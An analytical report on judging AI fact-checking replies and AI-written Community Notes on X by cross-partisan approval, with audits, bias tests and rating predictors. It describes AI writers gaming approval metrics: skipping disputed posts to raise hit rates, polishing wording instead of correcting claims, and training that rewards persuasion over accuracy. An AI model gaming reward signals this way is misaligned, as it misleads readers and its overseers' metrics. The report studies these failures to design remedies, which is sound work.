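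*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studies a cruder reward. A model writes several versions of a sales pitch, a campaign message or a post about a news event, and the researchers train it on the one that most of an audience prefers. This training produces harmful behaviour that nobody intended to teach, described in the subtitle as "emergent misalignment". Requiring approval from both sides would rule out messages that please only the majority, but the audience would still judge how appealing a text is.

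Some evidence suggests that presentation affects helpfulness scores as much as substance does. A collaborative note's score rose by an extra 0.085 when it incorporated a suggestion that challenged a claim, and by an extra 0.081 when it incorporated an editorial suggestion. These estimates come from only 285 revisions, and clearer wording does make a note more helpful. But a model trained on such scores could learn that polishing a sentence raises the score about as much as correcting it does, and polishing is much easier.

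Li and colleagues worry that training would also push notes towards a single, "optimally inoffensive" style. Bland notes are less informative when the evidence is one-sided. For example, "Officials dispute this claim" will annoy fewer people than "county records show that this claim is false", but it leaves out what the records show.

A trained writer may also learn to avoid disputed subjects. CN Grok can decline to write about any post, and X's rules reward writers for being selective. X sets each AI writer's daily limit by its hit rate, which is the number of published notes minus the number rated not helpful, all divided by the number submitted. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A false claim about an election may badly need a note, but if the two parties' raters are likely to disagree about the note, submitting one can lower the writer's limit.

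### What a higher publication rate shows

A hypothetical AI writer receives 100 misleading posts, 50 on uncontroversial subjects and 50 on disputed ones. Raters approve 20% of its notes on the uncontroversial subjects and 2% of its notes on the disputed ones. The table compares this writer with two possible successors, assuming that raters mark no notes "not helpful".

| | Notes submitted | Notes published | Publication rate |
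|---|---|---|---|
| Original writer | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| Same drafts, but skips disputed posts | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Writes on every post, with drafts raters like more | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Both successors have a publication rate of 20%. One now writes notes that raters prefer, while the other has only learned to predict which notes raters will reject, and readers get one note fewer. X's rules would raise the daily limit for either one from about 80 notes to 500.

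Real AI writers can do both at once. The Community Writer, for example, combines a trained writing model with filters that predict which posts and drafts will succeed, and it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Its publication rate therefore doesn't measure how much the writing has improved. Even in the bottom row of the table, the extra approval might come from better evidence or from smoother prose.

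Researchers could give the same posts to versions of the model from before and after training on cross-partisan ratings, and require a note on every post, including the disputed ones. Volunteers would rate the notes without knowing which version wrote them, and independent fact-checkers would judge their accuracy. If ratings rose but accuracy did not, the training would have taught the model to persuade.

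### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to check accuracy separately from approval. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for answers that a program verifies, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* credits this with large gains. A program can't verify most notes as a whole, but it can check parts of them, such as whether a link works or a quotation appears in the source. Rejecting any draft that fails such a check would be safer than deducting points, because a persuasive draft could earn the points back.

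So far, the evidence for automatic checks covers only the simplest ones. The Supernotes system rejected 8% of candidates for invalid links, some of which the language model had invented. With an older model, it rejected 22%. But a working link may not support the claim beside it, and De and colleagues leave that check for future work. The collaborative note system also rejects drafts that a language model judges likely to be inaccurate. The study of those notes measured their helpfulness and how quickly raters reached a verdict, so it does not show whether the filter works.

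Li and colleagues propose countering blandness by giving drafts extra reward for novelty, such as an unusual style or a different angle on the post, with notes by volunteers as examples. They don't test the idea. The Supernotes results give it slight support, since choosing from 100 varied drafts produced better notes than taking one at random. Novelty is easy to fake with odd phrasing, so the bonus should probably go only to drafts that have passed an accuracy check. Li and colleagues also suggest adjusting the bridging algorithm so it doesn't give too much weight to the polish of AI-written notes.

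Their third proposal would help the volunteer raters. One AI would attack a note by checking its sources and looking for contrary evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would decide which made the better case. This could expose false but convincing notes that a bridging reward misses. However, both AIs can be wrong, and reading a debate takes longer than reading a note, when ratings are already scarce.

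The closest evidence is about human note writers. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) asked 893 people to write notes and then revise them after reading feedback from GPT-4. The feedback argued against the note, supported it or restated it. Another 1,354 people, all Democrats or Republicans, rated the notes before and after revision. Among writers who engaged with the feedback, counterarguments improved the notes most, but writers were less likely to engage with counterarguments than with the other kinds of feedback.

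That experiment also measured perceived helpfulness, so it does not show that AI criticism makes notes more accurate or helps raters spot errors. A direct test would give volunteers a mix of true notes and well-written false ones, and show AI critiques to half of the volunteers. The critiques would be worth the extra reading time if the volunteers who saw them rejected more of the false notes but no more of the true ones.

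## Ways to apply the cross-partisan test to AI explanations

Training can make AI explanations more acceptable on average, but a platform still has to decide which ones its users see. People could approve each explanation before it appears or rate it afterwards. A panel could rate a sample from time to time, or a model could predict how people would rate each explanation.

### Human approval before display

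If X extended the rule for notes to Grok, X would hold back each Grok reply until volunteers with different viewpoints had rated it helpful. The best reason to do this is Li and colleagues' view that trust depends on who evaluates a note, not on who drafts it. It would also stop some errors before they reached readers, who often cannot tell an AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

The volunteers would need to submit many more ratings. *@Grok Is This True?* covers 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity. At the usual minimum of ten ratings each, the replies would have required 16.7 million ratings. Purnell's data contain 35.5 million ratings of notes from September 2025 to 23 March 2026, or about 5.3 million a month. At that rate, rating the replies would have taken the volunteers more than three months.

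Newer data give a similar result. *Fact-check?*, by Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren, uses a 10% random sample of the requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". The sample had 47,899 requests, which implies about 240,000 a month. Ten ratings for each reply would come to 2.4 million a month, which would increase volunteers' work by almost half.

Even that is optimistic, since the average AI-written note in Purnell's data received about 55 ratings, partly because notes on popular posts attract far more than they need. At 55 ratings per reply, the fact-checks alone would take two and a half times the current supply of ratings. Fact-checks were also only 7.6% of requests to the two assistants in 2025. Rating every reply ten times would have taken about 220 million ratings, nearly as many as the 235 million that volunteers have cast since 2021.

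X could reduce the number of answers volunteers have to rate by having them rate one answer per post and giving that answer to everyone who asks. The final sample for *Fact-check?* contains 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts, which suggests volunteers would have 20% fewer answers to rate. The true reduction would be larger, because a 10% sample misses most repeat requests. Grok gave 312 answers about the airport video that DFRLab studied, and volunteers would have needed to rate only one.

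Li and colleagues suggest going further and reusing an approved note on other posts that make the same claim. They warn that this could damage trust if people think the new post does not need the note. As one remedy, they suggest letting users vote against the match without voting against the note itself.

X would also have to change its code, which can never publish a note that confirms a post, however highly raters score it. Wack and Warren examined the code from August 2026 and found that both rules for publishing a note apply only to notes that call a post misleading. When Grok gave a verdict of true or false, it judged 51.4% of the posts true, so about half of its clear answers would be ineligible.

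X stopped giving any status to confirming notes in March 2022, after raters often complained that the tweet did not need a note. It later resumed giving them every status except "helpful", which it plans to add, according to its documentation. Raters may be ready for that change, since on the posts in the 2026 sample they marked confirming notes "helpful" 60.6% of the time and notes calling the post misleading 50.0% of the time. Across the whole platform, however, confirming notes do slightly worse.

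Even with enough raters and a new rule, prior approval would be slow. AI-written notes that received a status other than Needs More Ratings waited a median of 6.0 hours for it, and most AI-written notes never appeared. Someone who asked about a rumour on election night would probably have no answer the next morning.

A supporter of prior approval might argue that X could keep giving quick replies without approval and ask raters to approve one explanation for each of the most-questioned posts. Everyone would then see the approved explanation. AI-written notes already work in a similar way.

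### Display first and rating afterwards

Grok's replies could instead appear immediately, marked as unrated, while volunteers evaluate them. If raters who usually disagree found a reply unhelpful, X would withdraw or correct it and notify the person who asked. The main advantage is that people would still get an answer within about a minute.

It would also need fewer ratings, because about five can be enough to reject a note. But five ratings for each fact-check reply would still total 1.2 million a month, so X would probably have to focus on replies that many people had seen or that a reader had disputed.

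A wrong reply would have several hours to mislead people. In Purnell's data, about three quarters of the notes that reached a verdict did so within 15 hours, but the slowest tenth took about 45 hours or more. Withdrawing a reply does not remove it from readers' memories or from screenshots. For example, an unrated note about MSNBC's protest footage spread as a screenshot.

X knows who asked for a typical reply, so one message could reach most of the reply's audience. Correcting a viral post is much harder because millions of people may have seen it.

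It is unknown whether such a message would undo the mistake, and its wording could matter. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, an "unsure" verdict seemed to make false headlines more believable. "This reply is under review" might have a similar effect, so the message should give the corrected answer and the evidence for it. X could test this by sending the correction to a random half of the people who received a wrong reply, then asking both halves about the claim a few days later.

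Rating replies after they appear also means that a reply stays visible when raters deadlock, whereas requiring prior approval would keep it hidden. If the notes on Spencer Pratt's votes had been AI replies displayed this way, readers would have seen the 51 accurate ones, but also the eight that supported the false claim. A platform that displays replies before they are rated therefore needs a third label for those that many people have rated without agreeing.

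X could make some of these corrections without collecting new ratings. When volunteers publish a note, X could find earlier Grok replies in the thread that contradict it, ask Grok to reconsider them in light of the note, and message the people who received them. Most published notes appear within a day of the first question to Grok, so many of those people would get the message fairly soon. But few of the posts people ask about ever get a published note, and someone would need to check that the note was right before using it to overrule a reply.

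### Regular audits by a balanced panel

An audit would test the assistant as a whole rather than each reply. For example, an independent body could randomly sample 1,000 of Grok's public replies every three months and have 30 panellists rate each one, ten each from the left, centre and right. Panellists could first rate a set of existing notes, so that the auditors could place each panellist on the same viewpoint scale as X's volunteers.

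The audit would need 30,000 ratings, less than 1% of what volunteers submit in a month. If each rating takes 1.5 minutes at $15 an hour, as Purnell assumes for notes, the audit would cost about $11,000. It would not delay any replies, and it could cover private assistants if their developers supplied a random sample of replies with personal details removed.

With 1,000 replies, the share that passed would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the auditors split the replies evenly among ten topics, each topic would have 100 replies and a margin of about ten points. If they also compared two models within each topic, each model would have 50 replies and a margin of 14 points, and the auditors could detect only a large difference. To publish scores by model and topic, they would need a larger sample or several rounds combined.

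The auditors could also spread the same 30,000 ratings over 3,000 replies, with ten ratings each. That would estimate average approval more precisely, but the verdict on any one reply would be less reliable. Thirty ratings per reply are better if the aim is to count how many replies would pass the cross-partisan test.

A simple random sample would consist mostly of replies that hardly anyone saw, so the auditors should also draw a sample weighted toward popular replies. The public dashboard that Mantzarlis describes could help, since it lists the posts that attract the most English-language fact-checking requests, Grok's median reply to each one, and whether anyone has proposed or published a note. The panel could see half of the replies without the assistant's name, which would help separate reactions to the text from reactions to Grok's reputation.

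The panel would measure acceptance, so professional fact-checkers would have to judge the accuracy of the same replies separately. The invented example below shows why both groups need to judge the same replies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and accepted by both sides | 55% | 40% |
| Accurate but not accepted | 20% | 35% |
| Inaccurate but accepted | 5% | 20% |
| Inaccurate and not accepted | 20% | 5% |
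| **Total accurate** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Total accepted** | **60%** | **60%** |

The two models have the same totals, but people on both sides accept four times as many of Model B's errors. Auditors who checked accuracy on one sample and acceptance on another could not detect this difference.

Checking accuracy would cost far more than collecting the ratings. Purnell values professional checking at $55.11 an hour and assumes a note takes between 20 minutes and two hours. At that rate, having three fact-checkers each spend an hour on every reply would cost about $165,000. Three are better than one because professionals often disagree about difficult posts. People can even disagree about what a reply claims. Two people who sorted 100 of Grok's replies for *Fact-check?* into true, false, mixed or declined agreed on 84.

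The main weakness of an audit is that it doesn't protect readers from any particular bad reply. A quarterly sample could also miss a brief failure, since one change to Grok's instructions can affect every answer overnight. Auditors could partly address this by asking a fixed set of questions every day and investigating sudden changes in the answers. Publishing the topic scores beside the replies would help readers decide when to be careful. For example, someone who sees that fact-checkers found only half of an assistant's answers about war footage accurate has good reason to look further.

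### How the laboratories test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish tests of their models' political behaviour, but these tests measure something different from the cross-partisan test. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one.

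Another AI model grades each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores for less bias. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's viewpoint with stronger language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side of a question that has several legitimate answers;
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any political bias. Most ordinary questions aren't about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions.

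Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing political sides. For example, one asks for the case for Democratic healthcare policy and the other for the case for Republican healthcare policy. An AI grader checks whether the model helped equally well with both, acknowledged opposing arguments and agreed to answer. On the main measure, "even-handedness", Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

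The practice has continued with newer models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has one section on political bias and even-handedness and another on election integrity.

These tests are easy to repeat, and they can reveal a model that writes a full essay for one party and a few bullet points for the other. But a model can pass them without Democrats or Republicans accepting its answers. Grok 4 scored high, yet *@Grok Is This True?* found that reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when participants knew their source. The results do not contradict each other, because Anthropic tested a different version of Grok on different tasks, but even-handed writing evidently does not guarantee cross-partisan trust.

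An AI grader also removes the disagreement that a cross-partisan panel is meant to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness judgments, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar exercise. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the AI graders are more consistent. For a cross-partisan test, however, the 15% of judgments on which the human graders disagreed might be the most interesting, particularly if they disagreed along party lines.

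The AI graders also disagree with each other. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. The graders' results differed most on Llama 4.

Neither test scores whether an answer is true. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against the claim that officials rigged the Los Angeles count could do well on Anthropic's measure, though Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so a model can reject a false claim outright. But OpenAI's test excludes web search, and a fact-checking assistant depends heavily on the sources it finds.

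### Automated prediction of ratings

A model that predicts ratings could screen every AI reply before anyone reads it, including replies in private chats. This would take computing time but no volunteer time, and would add much less delay than waiting for people to rate the reply. The software that Miller and colleagues describe already screens notes this way, and X has published much of it.

**ClaimOpinion** is a small language model that X trained on notes' final statuses and the reasons raters ticked. Given a post and a draft note, it estimates whether raters will think the draft addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. The operator of any AI writer can use it before submitting a note. It evaluates the text without searching for evidence, so a well-written falsehood could score highly.

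X also uses ClaimOpinion to decide which AI writers to admit. A new writer submits practice notes, and X evaluates the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an automatic check for harassment and abuse. X then compares the practice notes' ClaimOpinion scores with those of notes that raters have approved in the past. At least 30% of the practice notes must score above the 20th percentile of approved notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

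The admission check is fairly easy to pass. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun the process, and 13 had not submitted the required 50 notes. Of the other 52, only five failed, all because of ClaimOpinion. The check keeps out poor writers, but passing it is weak evidence that any particular note will win approval.

The **Helpfulness Rejector** in X's own Community Writer has a more demanding task, predicting whether a particular note will be published on a particular post. It is a version of Grok that X trained for this purpose, and it can search the web before answering. The Community Writer runs it five times on each draft and sets a lower threshold for accepting the draft when more users have asked for a note.

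Other filters look for specific problems. One compares the draft with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures to avoid repeating mistakes. Another examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If a note says that a photograph is used out of context, the source must show exactly the same photograph. This screenshot check is closer to checking accuracy than predicting ratings is, and it would also be useful for Grok's replies.

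Even with these filters, X cannot predict approval very well. In the largest feed in June, the Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. Raters approved a note on 946, or 10.5% of the posts with a submission. Many of the other notes probably failed because too few people rated them, so the filters may be better at judging quality than at predicting approval. Still, if X had published every submitted note without waiting for volunteers to approve it, about 8,000 posts would have carried notes that had not passed the cross-partisan test.

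The **Deletion Model** takes over once people have begun to rate a note. It uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to predict the note's final status from the ratings so far and the reasons given for them. X supplies separate counts for raters at each end of the viewpoint scale and in the middle, so the model can distinguish three rejections on one side from three spread across the scale. It checks for new ratings every minute and can withdraw a note after three or four ratings if its confidence is very high, or after five at its normal threshold. If X displayed Grok's replies before people rated them, a similar model could remove bad ones sooner.

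Finally, **quotas** reward AI writers whose notes do well with real raters by tying their daily limits to their hit rates. When X calculates a hit rate over 14 days, it leaves out notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so that writers do not suffer for covering obscure posts. The daily limit rises steeply with the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
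| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

For example, suppose a writer has 200 counted notes, of which raters approved 30 and rejected six. Its hit rate is 12%, and it may submit 110 notes a day. If raters rejected at least eight of its last ten notes that received a verdict, the limit drops to two a day. X could similarly restrict Grok's replies on any topic where a panel had recently rejected many of them.

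A model trained on past ratings also learns what raters have overlooked. The Community Writer chooses which posts to draft notes for partly by predicting which will receive a published note. None of the notes refuting the claim about Pratt's votes was published, so the model learns that such posts are unlikely to receive one. It learns the same about vaccine claims that volunteers found too difficult to check. A filter trained this way would tend to block accurate answers about disputed elections and difficult science, but pass mistakes that both sides believe.

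These errors can also go unnoticed, because a draft that the filter blocks never receives the ratings that might prove the filter wrong. X could keep testing the filter by sending volunteers a small random share of the blocked drafts. In the largest feed in June, the filters stopped drafts on about 67,800 posts. Submitting 1% of those drafts and collecting ten ratings for each would take fewer than 7,000 ratings over four weeks. This would show where the predictions had become too strict, but finding the raters' own mistakes would take the same kind of separate accuracy check that an audit needs.

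### Whether a requested reply needs less approval than a label

These practical choices reflect disagreements about principle. According to Miller and colleagues, a founding principle of Community Notes is that "users, not the platform or an AI" control which notes appear. X does not apply this principle to Grok's replies, so in practice it requires more approval for context attached to a post than for an answer someone requested.

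A reasonable argument for the distinction is that a published note appears under another person's post, where every reader sees it, and may embarrass the author. A reply appears under Grok's name because someone asked for it, and usually has a tiny audience. Bobek and colleagues describe AI assistants as an early layer that complements crowd-written notes, but point out that the replies lack outside validation.

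Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute, objects to relying on the replies at all. In Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, Mahadevan criticises X for having people ask "a tool known for hallucinating" to check facts. Mahadevan teaches people to leave the post and compare other sources. Al Jazeera found that users called on Grok 2.3 million times in one week of June 2025, which suggests many prefer the quicker method.

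A user's request justifies showing an AI reply quickly, but does not make an error less harmful to that user. People who ask "is this true?" may rely on the answer more than people who happen to notice a label. The distinction between requested replies and labels also weakens when hundreds of people ask about the same post, because Grok's public answers then appear alongside it much as a label would, although they may contradict one another.

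Wack and Warren want platforms to consider displaying notes that say a post is true if they meet the same standards of evidence and agreement as notes that call a post misleading.

### Whether agreement gives partisans a veto

DiResta argues that the cross-partisan test lets partisans block well-supported corrections, while Keith Coleman accepts that some notes will be missing so that readers trust the rest.

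Purnell argues, more optimistically, that better writing can overcome some of the deadlock. In Purnell's data, X published 15.8% of AI-written notes on political subjects but 5.7% of human-written ones. For war and conflict, the figures were 13.2% and 7.1%. Part of the gap must arise because the AI systems wrote notes on posts that other users had already flagged. Neutral wording and good sources probably help too, but they did not help the 13 notes that AI systems wrote on their own to refute the claim about Pratt's votes.

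Notes fail for several reasons, only some of them partisan, so Coleman and DiResta could both be right about different notes. X could respect both concerns by keeping a deadlocked note off the post and having Grok show it only to people who ask about the claim. The note would appear with its sources and a statement that raters disagreed, so an undecided reader could examine the evidence.

### Whether a platform's owner should control an unrated explainer

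Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the news agency AFP she was concerned that AI assistants can give biased answers after people change the assistants' instructions, according to The Sun Malaysia. The article followed Grok's unprompted references to "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification". Musk had previously promoted the unfounded claim that South Africa's leaders were calling for such a genocide.

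OpenAI and Anthropic use a different arrangement, in which each company controls its assistant, sets a standard of political fairness and publishes the results of its own tests. Anthropic has also released its test for other developers to repeat, and acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Publishing this information is more open than asking users to trust the company, but the company still chooses the questions, the grader and the definition of a good answer.

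Community Notes also limits the owner's power because outsiders can rerun its scoring code on the public ratings and look for interference, even though X writes that code and most of the published AI notes. Outsiders can read Grok's replies and published instructions, but they cannot confirm which instructions, model version and search results produced a particular reply.

If X attached that information to each public reply, researchers could investigate Holan's concern directly. They could match false claims that Musk had promoted with equally popular false claims from other prominent accounts, and compare how often Grok corrected each group.
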